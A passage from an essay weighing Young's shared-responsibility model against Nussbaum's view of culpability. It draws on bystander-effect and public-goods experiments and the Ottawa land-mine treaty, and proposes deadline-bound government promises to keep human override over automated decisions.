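Young had an answer to part of this. Her model supplements the liability model, so a company that lied to legislators about its products would still be to blame for lying. She also allowed people to criticise those who neglect a shared responsibility, but not to blame them as they would a criminal. The senator might find it hard to tell such criticism from blame. Nussbaum seems right about the senator, who knew what she ought to do, could have done it and chose not to, which is close to the ordinary description of culpability.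 Young's warning that blame makes people defensive may still be good advice for speaking to the senator in 2026.

### Can a shared duty move anyone?

The best-known evidence that it can't is a 1968 experiment by the American psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, but was actually a recording. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening too.

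Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander stepped in, and this was more likely when more people were present. These bystanders could see the danger and one another, whereas Darley and Latané's students sat alone in separate rooms. The gradual loss of human influence is more like the students' situation, because each manager sees only a small piece of it.

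People also care what others do. In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr had 44 students play a game in which each could keep some money or put it into a common fund that benefited the whole group. About half were willing to give more if the others gave more, while almost a third gave nothing regardless of what the others did. In related experiments by Fehr and Gächter, giving declined from round to round as willing contributors grew tired of selfish players. When players could pay to fine one another, giving rose, and in groups whose members stayed the same it came close to the maximum.

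A student with a few francs at stake has little in common with a bank deciding how many clerks to replace, but the results support Nussbaum more than Young. Many people will do their share if they expect others to do theirs, and that expectation seems to last longer when there is a penalty for shirking.

Campaigners can combine the two views by dividing a shared duty into tasks and giving each party its own task and deadline. No single government was to blame for the world's land mines, but each member of the Ottawa treaty had to destroy its own stockpile by a set date. When Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their deadlines in March 2008, campaigners and other members could say exactly who had failed to do what. For AI, a government might promise that by a certain year a person will be able to overrule any automated decision about benefits, policing or the use of force, and that it will keep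 enough trained staff to do so. A minister who missed that deadline would have broken a promise to help prevent the gradual loss of human influence, even though the minister had not caused that loss.
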